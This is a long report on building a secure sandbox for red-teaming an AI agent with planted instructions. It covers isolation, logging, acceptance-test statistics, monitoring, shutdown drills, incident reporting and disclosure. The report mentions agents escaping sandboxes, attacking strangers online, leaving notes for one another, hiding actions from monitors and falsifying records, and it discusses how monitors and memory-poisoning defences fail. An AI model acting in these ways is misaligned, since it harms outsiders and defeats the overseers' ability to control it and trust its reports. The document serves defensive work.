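Every invented address should end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. If the imitation fails and the agent looks for the address on the real internet, it won't reach anyone's real system. The greater risk of a poor imitation is misleading evidence, because an agent that realises the office is fake may behave differently from one that believes it is real.

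#### Protected logs

A separate machine holds the log and numbers each entry so that gaps are visible. Nobody on the team has permission to change or delete entries. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI was expanding its security logging in August.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a log can be incomplete without anyone noticing. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to Diario TI, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

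The invented project can easily check its logs because its model and its tools are in different places. The company's servers record every tool request the model makes, and the facility records every tool call its software carries out. A program can compare the two lists after each run. A request without a matching call, or a call without a matching request, means that one record is wrong. The host needs logs to tell whether the other layers contained the agent, although logs do not contain it themselves.

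#### Prompts and refusals

An instruction to the agent such as "do not contact outside systems" is worth including, because a missing instruction then can't explain misbehaviour, but it should not count as a barrier. The instructions may also be wrong, as they were about internet access in OpenAI's tests at Irregular. There is even more reason not to rely on prompts in the invented project, because the team is testing whether planted text can override them. The host can't rely on the agent to refuse harmful requests either, because the company has reduced its refusals.

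There is a little evidence on how well the other layers do without refusals. Belio (2026), in *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, attacked an agent on a platform that his employer, Red Hat, sells. He sent 91 hostile prompts at each of three levels of protection. The agent ran on a model whose refusals somebody had removed, so only the infrastructure could stop it. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, gives the main results:

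- Attempts to extract credentials succeeded 50 to 67% of the time without a sandbox and never with one.
- Attempts to gain wider control through the platform's management interface fell from 40% to zero once network rules blocked them.
- Attacks that planted lasting content in the agent's memory got past all three levels.

The zeros are limited evidence because Belio spread the 91 prompts over six kinds of attack, about 15 each, and no success in 15 independent tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. He was also testing his employer's product. But the direction of the results is plausible, and the failure is useful to know about. The facility can address it by wiping the agent's memory and restoring the mock office from a clean copy after every run.

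### How AISI and OpenAI rebuilt their environments

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents used their internet access against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber security, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It describes this as the first phase of the work.

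Isolation and task design affect each other. An agent that finds no permitted solution, as in some of AISI's faulty July tasks, has a reason to try a forbidden one. A few days before the incident, AISI had also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The invented team can reduce this risk with little effort. Before the first run, a person completes each office task with the agent's tools to confirm that it is possible. The agent also gets a way to report that it can't finish, because an agent that can't give up may keep looking for other routes.

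OpenAI restricted network access more than AISI did. On 20 September, one of its models exploited a misconfigured service to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI paused training and resumed it on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify broader access, but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve. To fix the original fault, it added blocks in two independent layers and limited the service to approved addresses and types of request.

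OpenAI's testing method is the part most worth copying. OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure and gave them the source code and configuration. For one series of tests, it also gave them full control of the server that runs the virtual machines. Those tests therefore began as if the sandbox had already failed and the agents had evaded the monitoring, and they measured only whether the outer barrier would hold. A test of the outer barrier has to start inside it, because if the agents had spent all their time on the container, OpenAI would have learned nothing about the firewall. This is also the reply to some readers on a programmers' forum, who scoffed that OpenAI had given its agents every tool and then acted surprised.

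In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether they found routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines. They found fewer as the campaign went on, though OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about today. It now uses such tests to help decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. Almost all of this is the company's own account, and outsiders have confirmed only parts of it, such as the published software fixes.

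The Australian guidance, AISI's changes and OpenAI's environment all avoid relying on the model's good behaviour alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxing as one of four measures, alongside model alignment, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Their approaches to internet access differ. ASD tells testers to work out how an agent could misuse network access, AISI keeps such access under tighter control, and OpenAI removes it from training and most tests. This partly reflects the work they do. OpenAI trains models in so many runs that even a rare failure will eventually happen. AISI runs far fewer tests, and some are meant to show what an attacker with an internet connection could do.

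### The dispute over internet access

AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. CyberScoop reports that this access was standard in the institute's cyber tests. In August, security specialists debated whether sandboxes should have controlled connections to the internet. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers are obliged to find out what models can do, and that this requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat.

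His argument has some merit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test proves a model has an ability, but the model may be capable of more than it has shown. If an agent fails offline because it cannot look something up, testers may underestimate what it could do for a criminal, and a government that relied on the result would be badly prepared.

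The case against connecting sandboxes to the internet is that AISI's agents have already misused such access against real people. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, says that models are being tested on the internet whether anyone intends it or not, and that this cannot be undone. That does not justify deliberately opening more connections. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Irregular has an interest in the outcome, since its own configuration mistakes let models out.

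Neither side has published measurements of how much ability an offline test misses. Until then, testers who want live access should have to identify which part of the task fails offline. Often the task will need only a tool or manual that staff could copy into the sandbox beforehand.

#### Three ways to supply the web

The choice is wider than open or closed. The ratings in this table are general judgements, and a particular project may differ.

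| | Realism | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation, with no outside connection of any kind | Limited to what staff carry in | Highest, with staff and model on site | Lowest for outsiders, though people can still carry things out |
| Recorded copies and simulated services, with a few connections for administration | Good for reading and office work, poor for sites that change constantly | Moderate, mostly for collecting pages and building services | Low if the remaining connections are secure |
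| A narrow approved list of live sites | High for the sites on the list | Cheap to set up, expensive to supervise | Highest of the three, because real people use the sites |

In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the news site Lowyat.NET cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that full isolation would require research teams to work at the data centres. He doubted that the security gain would justify this burden. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer added that training draws on many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments, but still considered the problem solvable.

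These objections concern companies with thousands of researchers. The hypothetical team has only four people, who can travel to one building for twelve weeks. Their obstacle is that a facility with no outside connection would need its own copy of the model's weights, which the company has good reasons to keep to itself. Isolating the facility completely would reduce the chance of an attack on outsiders but make theft of the model more likely.

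The safety of an approved list depends on what the agent can do at each destination. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant only for installing software, and AISI's agents left notes for one another on GitHub, which many programmers need and where anyone can post. A host that needs a list should prefer destinations where the agent can read but not write, and should check what else each service can contact.

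For the invented project, recorded copies are the best choice. The hidden instructions have to be in pages the team controls, because planting them on a live site could hijack strangers' agents. The research question doesn't depend on today's news or on a real person's reply. The team loses some realism because saved pages do not change, and it should say so when it reports its results.

### The acceptance test

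Before admitting the company's agent, the facility has to test whether the barriers work. Suppose it runs 300 trials in which an agent tries to contact a marked computer just outside the boundary. The facility owns this computer, so a successful attempt would harm nobody. The agent fails every time.

The result sounds excellent. To see how much it proves, let p be the chance of a breach in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of 300 clean trials is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

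(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true breach rate were 1%, the facility would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no breach. A quick way to get the 1% figure is to divide 3 by the number of trials without a breach.

A rate of 1% would mean about 20 breaches in the 2,000 runs of the project. Even a rate ten times lower would probably not be good enough. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one breach is

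1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The next table shows how many clean trials it would take to do better by testing alone.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still compatible with them | Chance of at least one breach in 2,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 117,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 5% |

To show directly that the whole project has at most a 5% chance of a breach, the facility would need 58 times as many trials as the project has runs. No university could afford that. The 300 trials are still worth doing because they expose gross errors. A fault that lets the agent out in one run in twenty has practically no chance of going undetected in 300 trials, and a connection that someone forgot to close should show up on the first day.

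#### Testing each layer separately

The facility can reduce the number of trials it needs by copying OpenAI and testing the outer barrier on the assumption that the inner one has failed. It runs 300 trials against the virtual machine and another 300 from a computer that the agent already fully controls. If neither barrier fails in its trials, each fails at most about 1% of the time. If the failures are also independent, both barriers fail together at most once in 10,000 runs. Showing this by testing the two together would take 30,000 trials.

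The layers need to be independent, because a second layer adds nothing if the same forgotten password opens both. A service shared by several layers is dangerous for the same reason. Someone has to read the configuration to look for weaknesses the layers share, since trials alone are unlikely to find one that no agent happened to try. Models can help with this. In July, AISI described how it had used them to search its own platform for configuration mistakes. Such a search can't help with a connection that is open on purpose, as AISI's was later that month.

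#### Why an adaptive agent breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that trials are independent and have the same probabilities. This assumption does not hold for an agent that searches for a way out of the sandbox.

A barrier against an agent fails when the agent knows of a particular flaw in it, rather than at random. No trial ends in a breach until someone discovers the flaw, but nearly every trial can afterwards. A long record without breaches is therefore little evidence of how well the barrier will hold after the discovery.

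Information can also pass from one run to the next. Agents at both OpenAI and AISI reused what earlier agents had left behind. Restoring every machine from a clean copy prevents this inside the facility and is the easiest way to make the trials more independent.

Trials that use the same model and instructions tend to repeat the same approaches. If the 300 trials amount to 30 different approaches, each repeated ten times, they provide only about as much evidence as 30 trials, and the highest rate compatible with the results rises from 1% to almost 10%. Varying the instructions and using more than one model makes the test more informative without making it longer.

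Finally, the project will differ from the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that test results support statistical predictions only for tasks from the same set as those in the test. The invented team will spend twelve weeks improving its hidden instructions, so the agent in run 1,900 will face wordings that did not exist during the acceptance test. AISI has also found that agents show greater ability when testers let them use more computing, so a five-minute trial is weak evidence of what an agent can do in a forty-minute run.

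The breach rate is probably lower in ordinary project runs than in the trials, where the agent is ordered to escape. In the project it sorts mail and looks up prices, and most of the planted instructions concern the tools in the office. Nobody knows how large the difference is, and the facility should not give a figure for it.

#### What the facility should require

The facility can run the acceptance test in four stages before the twelve weeks begin:

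1. A member of staff tries to reach the outside by every connection on the network plan and records each result.
2. The company's agent makes 300 attempts from its normal position in the mock office, with as much time as in a real run.
3. The strongest suitable model that the facility can get makes 300 attempts on the outer barrier, starting with full control of the inner computer.
4. Staff rehearse the emergency shutdown, as ASD recommends, and check that every credential stops working.

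At the project's pace of 33 runs a day, the second stage takes nine working days. The company has to set its cap high enough to allow for the additional questions. The third stage doesn't need the unreleased agent, so the facility can run a model with published weights on a separate test copy of the environment.

A single breach in stage 2 or 3 fails the test. The facility repairs the flaw and starts that stage again from zero. It may not discard the failed trial and keep the other 299, because those trials tested the barrier as it was before the repair. The same rule applies to later changes. If somebody changes a firewall setting in the fifth week, the earlier results apply only to the old setting, and the facility has to repeat the affected stages before the next run.

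Even after passing, the team starts with the least dangerous work. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and ASD's cyber security centre published joint guidance on deploying agents, and Mondaq reports that it recommends beginning with lower-risk tasks. The invented team therefore begins with the 400 baseline runs with published attacks, first on the version of the agent that the company plans to sell and then on the one with reduced refusals. If the agent tries to cross the boundary in these runs, even unsuccessfully, the team stops before it tries its own attacks.

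## Watching the work, stopping it and reporting incidents

The invented team has begun its 400 baseline runs behind barriers that passed their test. That test could not rule out a breach, so the host also has to notice problems and stop them quickly. In July, AISI's agents acted against strangers for up to three days because nobody was monitoring the test itself. After that summer's incidents, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

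### What the host records

The facility should record the agent's requests that it blocks, as well as the agent's reading, reasoning, tool calls and network traffic. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists rejected actions and tool calls among the evidence operators should preserve under the US government's ten voluntary incident practices. A blocked request to an outside address does no harm, but it may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way out of the sandbox.

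The host also needs a record of each run's setup. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a configuration error three months later could tell a customer which runs the error affected. To answer this, the facility has to store the model version, the configuration, who approved it and any changes since the previous run. Without these records, one wrong setting could cast doubt on all 2,000 runs.

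The host logs which researcher signs in, starts or stops a run, opens each file, or copies the attack software. These logs can expose a thief or clear an honest researcher whose login someone stole. The host does not need to record keystrokes, camera footage, private messages or anything on personal devices.

The researchers learn about this logging from the signed terms before they first log in, and the same rules apply to all of them. If the host monitored the doctoral student more closely because of her nationality, it would be discriminating in the way it refused to at admission.

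Investigators want to keep records for a long time, but privacy law generally favours deleting personal data early. National Law Review advises organisations to settle this conflict before an incident. The facility could delete the researchers' records six months after the project and the agent's logs a year after publication, unless investigators still need them.

### Who reads the records

The team reads the agent's logs as research data. Others should read them too, because a researcher facing a deadline has a reason to dismiss an odd tool call. Duty staff employed by the host organization therefore handle the alerts, and their pay does not depend on whether the project finishes.

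Only the host's security officer reads the records about researchers, after an alert or in a spot check that a second person has approved. The company does not see them, and neither does the professor, because she supervises the doctoral student and could use them to judge how hard the student works.

The duty staff also need checking, since the host wants its sandbox to look safe. METR and Redwood Research tested a form of outside review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

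Those terms gave the evaluators deep access, but readers of the summary can't tell how much is missing from it. For the invented project, someone from another institution should inspect a sample of alerts each month, including some that duty staff dismissed. This reviewer may publish the number of alerts and say whether the host or the company removed anything from the account.

### How AISI and OpenAI monitor their agents

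After the July incident, AISI committed to introducing a monitor that can flag or block out-of-scope actions in real time during an evaluation, and it had done so by 1 October. There seem to be no published figures for how many of these actions the monitor catches, how fast it reacts or how often it raises a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

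If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the August rule, doubt alone would have been a reason to pause the flagged run that on-call staff let continue in June. But the rule as announced depended on people to carry it out, and some of them belonged to the research team whose work would stop. OpenAI also allowed itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour after the system first detected a possible problem.

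OpenAI has since shortened this. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that high-priority alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and that some critical alerts pause the work automatically. A random 5% of the activity that the first detectors don't flag gets further review, in case they missed something. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that the system covers every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

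The published results are encouraging but thin:

- **A replay of the Hugging Face incident.** The improved system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had used the incident to improve the system, so this says little about an unfamiliar one.
- **A real case in September.** The system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This is better evidence, but it is a single case.
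- **An earlier monitor for coding agents.** AI News, a weak source, reports that it caught every incident that employees had reported and left less than 0.1% of agent activity uncovered. Nobody can tell from this how many incidents both the monitor and the employees missed.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of real incidents that its system misses, the system's false-alarm rate, or how often the 30-minute rule has led to a pause. A host that wanted a similar monitor would need the first two figures to plan staffing.

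The facility can estimate them itself by staging incidents. A staff member runs 50 harmless scripts that imitate out-of-scope actions in the mock office and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 45, the measured rate is 90%, though with so few trials the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. The monitor may also do worse with a real agent than with a script. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The facility should therefore repeat the trials whenever the company supplies a new version.

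### How many alerts the invented project would produce

Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 runs go out of scope, and that the monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The expected number of alerts is

0.90 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,990 = 9 + 19.9 ≈ 29.

The monitor catches, on average, nine of the ten runs it should flag, and it also raises 20 false alerts. That makes about one alert every two working days, of which fewer than one in three is real. The chance that the monitor catches all ten runs is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

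The result depends on numbers that nobody will know before the project starts:

| Assumption | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Only 1 run goes out of scope | 21 | 0.9 | 4% |
| The monitor catches 99% but wrongly flags 5% of runs | 109 | 9.9 | 9% |
| The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each step, with 40 steps in a run | 668 | 9 | 1% |

The last row shows how easily a host could misread a supplier's false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% per step becomes about 33% per run when a run has 40 steps (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). Staff who have to clear 668 alerts, nearly all of them false, will soon stop reading them carefully.

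The host also has to decide what triggers an alert. When the agent obeys a planted instruction and forwards invented mail to a dummy account, that is a research result and doesn't need an alert. If this happened in a tenth of runs and the monitor flagged each one, staff would have 200 more alerts to review. The monitor should ignore actions the approved plan expects and flag everything else, such as a request to an unlisted address or an attempt to open the log.

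#### The reviewers' hours

If an initial check takes half an hour, 29 alerts take about 15 hours. Fully investigating a real alert might take one person an eight-hour day, so nine would take 72 hours. The total is about 87 hours, or seven hours a week, which most hosts can manage.

Being available takes more staff time than reviewing does. The computer runs around the clock on 60 working days, for a total of 1,440 hours, and two-thirds of that time falls outside an eight-hour working day. About 19 of the 29 alerts would therefore arrive when the building is nearly empty.

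None of these hours helps catch a run that the monitor misses. The researchers read one run in ten in full, so they have a 10% chance of reading that run. Comparing the company's log with the facility's could also reveal it, as could the marked computer outside the boundary, which the facility can leave in place as an alarm after the acceptance test.

### Why the run should stop before anyone decides

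Half an hour for deliberation may suit a training run that lasts for days, but a run in the invented project lasts at most 43 minutes. If alerts are spread evenly over the run, the run would end before the half hour was up in about 70% of cases. An agent can also do a good deal of harm in that time. One of Anthropic's agents had a malicious package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

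The facility's monitor should therefore stop the run at once, and staff should investigate afterwards. The 20 false alarms would waste at most 14 hours of computing, and the team can repeat those runs.

Automatic stops can distort the results, because the monitor is more likely to interrupt runs in which the agent does something unusual. Suppose the monitor interrupts 29 of 2,000 runs, and the agent obeys a planted instruction in 100 of the 1,971 that finish. The rate across all 2,000 runs would be between 5.0%, if the agent would have obeyed in none of the interrupted runs, and 6.5%, if it would have obeyed in all of them. The team should publish both figures and keep the repeated runs separate.

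The host should pay somebody to answer the telephone when an alert stops the agent at night, about three times every two weeks. The agent stays off until that person has cleared the alert. Without night cover, the next run would have to wait until somebody arrived in the morning, an average delay of eight hours. Over 19 such delays, the team would lose about 150 hours, or roughly 200 runs, which is a tenth of the project.

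### The shutdown drill

Any researcher or duty staff member may stop a run without asking permission. Nobody has to justify a false alarm, because people who fear an awkward conversation with their professor will wait too long. The company can stop the project at any time by cutting off access to the model. Only the host's management may authorize a restart.

The drill follows the steps of a real shutdown:

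1. The person who notices the problem stops the agent, which also closes the connection to the company's model.
2. Duty staff turn off the automatic cleaning, which would destroy the evidence, and copy the machine's memory and disks.
3. They cancel every credential the agent could have reached, and then try each one to make sure it no longer works.
4. The company stops any other copy of the agent in the project, and preserves the model version and its own log.
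5. Somebody outside the team searches earlier runs with the same setup for similar behaviour.

Step 3 needs a list drawn up in advance. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing the credentials that programs use, such as keys and service accounts. He also recommends deciding beforehand what staff can isolate and what harm could result from doing nothing. In the invented project, the list includes the token for the run, the login to the company's model and the accounts on the mail server. If a researcher's login may be involved, duty staff suspend that too.

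The evidence may be unreliable, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records. Staff should compare the agent's own account with the protected log and the company's list of tool requests. According to National Law Review's summary, the US practices call for people to verify the main facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them.

The monitor can fail as well. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a shutdown policy for monitors that stop working or are tampered with. The facility's monitor can send a signal every minute, and the run ends if two in a row fail to arrive.

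AISI's shutdown in July took about an hour. A facility with one computer should complete the first step within a minute and the first three within an hour. At least one drill should take place at night and without warning, to test whether anyone answers the telephone outside office hours.

#### What must be true before the restart

Management may restart the project when:

- staff have found the cause, or have removed the tool or connection that made the action possible;
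- they have rebuilt the environment from copies they know to be clean;
- the monitor, the log, the firewall and the stop have each passed a new test;
- a replay of the incident sets off the alarm at a stage when staff could still have prevented harm;
- the assessment panel has looked at the project again, and a named manager has signed a statement of the remaining risk.

Most of this list comes from the US practices, which leave the final decision to senior leadership. The replay is necessary but, like OpenAI's, it is weak evidence, because a monitor that staff have just adjusted to catch one incident may still miss the next.

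OpenAI has also restarted work in stages. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how an OpenAI model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. The invented team could likewise resume with its published attacks before returning to its own. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, and a twelve-week project would lose about 260 runs to a pause of that length.

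### Whom to tell, and in what order

Staff should first notify the people affected outside the sandbox, who may be the only ones able to limit the damage. These people may also be unaware of the incident, as were two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents attacked. The proposed times below run from when staff have good reason to believe that an outsider is affected.

| Whom to tell | When | What they need |
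|---|---|---|
| Affected outsiders | Within an hour | What the agent did, the times, the addresses it used, and someone to call |
| Model owner | Immediately afterwards | The run, the model version, and a request to stop other copies |
| Authorities | The same day, or sooner if the law requires it | The known facts, and what is still uncertain |
| Public | As soon as the affected people have had time to protect themselves, and within 30 days | What happened, the cause, and what the host has changed |

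The host should make the first call without waiting for a complete account. It should also notify intermediaries, such as a company whose server the agent used to reach someone else. AISI told GitHub, where its agents had been active, before publishing its account. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted.

Lawyers may slow down incident reporting. A lawyer's article in National Law Review suggests that organisations investigate under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings stay protected in court. It also notes that the practices call for sharing timelines and transcripts with the people affected. The host's contracts should give priority to sharing, because a hospital trying to find an intruder can't use findings that are withheld as privileged.

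A weakness that the team finds in the model, without any incident, follows a different procedure, because nobody outside is in immediate danger.

### The reporting duties in force

Of the rules in this table, only the European one is a legal duty today.

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | In force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A report of serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay |
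| US incident practices | Voluntary | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Reports of incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA's centre |
| US Senate bill | Proposed | Large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon | A report of security incidents within 72 hours |
| Changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Announced in October 2026 | Not yet settled | Reports of serious incidents and near misses |

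Article 55 binds the company that provides the model if the model is among the most capable general-purpose ones. It does not bind the university or the facility. The company can report only what it knows, so the contract should require the host to inform it of incidents immediately. TNW wrote in August that it was up to regulators to decide whether the summer's incidents counted as serious under the Act, and that no European authority had publicly said it had been notified of them.

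Other laws may apply to the same event. An escape that exposes personal data can trigger a report under data-protection law, and the US practices don't change existing duties to report cyber incidents to CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British government was still working out many of the details of its plans.

The American definition of an incident fits the invented project badly. The practices cover an "SI control incident" (SI, for "super intelligence", is now the federal government's term for AI), in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's controls. Actions caused by an adversary's hidden instructions do not count as uninstructed.

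Suppose a technician opens a connection for an update and forgets to close it. The agent then reads a planted instruction to forward a file and emails the file to a real clinic. This is probably not a control incident in the American sense, because the agent was following the planted text, but it might have been one if the agent had chosen the clinic itself. One stray email is also far less serious than the deaths and disrupted infrastructure included in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The clinic has received the same message in either case, so the host should call it within the hour, tell the company, and send CAISI a voluntary report that explains both the forgotten connection and the planted instruction.

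## Deciding what may be published

After its last run, the hypothetical team has a draft paper, a folder of hidden instructions that work, a program that writes new ones, and the logs of 2,000 runs. Publishing all of this would give strangers a working attack, but the company's future customers would be unaware of a risk if the team published nothing. The team therefore needs a separate decision for each kind of material.

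### Default rules for six kinds of material

These defaults are a proposal. Anyone who wants to depart from one should give a reason in writing.

| Material | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weakness | Publish after the owner has had time to respond | Customers can't guard against a risk they have never heard of |
| Aggregate results, such as failure rates | Publish, including failed and interrupted runs | An attacker learns little except that the agent is worth trying |
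| Method | Publish the general approach, but not the steps that turn it into a working attack | Other researchers need it to check the result, and owners need it to test their own agents |
| Working attacks and the tools that produce them | Withhold, but send examples to the owners of affected models | They give the most uplift, and using them takes no skill |
| Logs | Keep them at the host and publish a cleaned sample | They contain successful attacks, the model's secrets and perhaps personal data |
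| Model secrets | Never publish without the owner's consent | The company supplied them in confidence, and the findings rarely depend on them |

The third and fourth rows can be hard to tell apart. Italian academics used poetry to get past a model's refusals, a method so simple that a one-line description reveals the attack. The host can test a draft paper by giving it to a competent programmer who has not seen the project and allowing one working day to build an attack on the model with published weights. If the attack works, the draft reveals too much.

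The programmer should have an AI assistant, because attackers may have one too. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI tools to turn patches, announcements and sample code into working attacks.

### Coordinated disclosure without a complete repair

With ordinary software, researchers report a flaw, the supplier writes a patch, and the details appear once the patch is available. Users then have to install it quickly. Help Net Security reports that an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure and five more within seven.

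Hidden instructions fit this procedure only partly. The non-profit MITRE includes prompt injection in its public catalogue of weaknesses, so the team's finding belongs to a recognised type. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many come from the training data or from how the model learns, so an engineer cannot remove them by correcting a single faulty line.

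#### What counts as a repair

The company can block particular wordings, retrain the agent, or remove the tools that make an attack harmful. Whichever it chooses, the contract should define a repair as passing a test that uses wordings the company has not seen.

The team writes ten new wordings and keeps them off the company's servers until the company says it has finished the repair. The team then runs the new wordings on both the old and the repaired versions, and ten old wordings on the repaired version only. With 20 runs of each wording on each version, this takes 600 runs, or about 18 working days. The team has to arrange this extra access beforehand, since its accounts would otherwise close on the project's last day.

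Suppose the new wordings succeed in 18% of runs on the old version and 12% on the repaired one, on which the old wordings succeed in only 1%. The company has then taught its agent to recognise wordings it has seen, and someone who tries a new one still has a good chance of succeeding.

#### Two deadlines instead of one

The proposed contract lets the team publish the existence of the weakness, the rates and the general method 90 days after its report, whether or not the company has repaired the agent. The team must withhold the working instructions until the repair passes the test. If the team had to wait for a complete repair before publishing anything, the company could block the paper forever by never finishing one.

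The weakness has no fix, which is a reason to tell customers about it on time. They can't patch the model, but they can stop it from sending mail without a person's approval. Waiting longer would leave them without this protection and wouldn't benefit them.

The company can get one 30-day extension if it shows that a repair is under way. The 90 days end early if the company releases the agent unrepaired, somebody else publishes the weakness, or criminals begin to use it. European law also treats active exploitation of a flaw as urgent. From 11 September 2026, it is due to require an early warning within 24 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research.

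Repairs can be slow even for ordinary software. Anthropic formally reported 530 serious flaws that its Mythos model had found to the maintainers of the affected programs. By 22 May they had patched 75, about 14%, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Some reports may have been recent, so the final share could be much higher. The hypothetical team should still send the company one report with 30 examples instead of 30 separate ones.

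#### Who else needs to know

If the attack also works on the second model, it affects more than the company that owns the agent. The second model's developer can publish a better version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Other companies' agents may share the weakness.

A report to one developer is unlikely to reach the others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The researcher has to tell each company separately, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. Some forms also exclude certain findings. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three.

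FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, replaces these forms with one. The researcher fills in at least six fields, and the system produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download the report or select recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. By default the system keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws that would attract thieves. Its builders consulted 49 experts, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

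A longer list of recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the attack before the models are fixed, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 45% with thirty. The team should therefore send working examples only to owners whose models it has shown to be vulnerable, and a general description to everyone else.

The team may have trouble finding out which competitors are vulnerable, because the competitors' terms of service may forbid the test. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, now has a safe harbour for good-faith AI research, according to *Policy Pulse*. The team should check whether a competitor has adopted this safe harbour before testing its product.

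#### The federal clearinghouse

The June 2026 executive order on AI also led to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as a voluntary scheme for software flaws that AI has discovered. The scheme passes them on through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle may not be the right place for the invented project's finding, which is a flaw that people discovered in an AI model.

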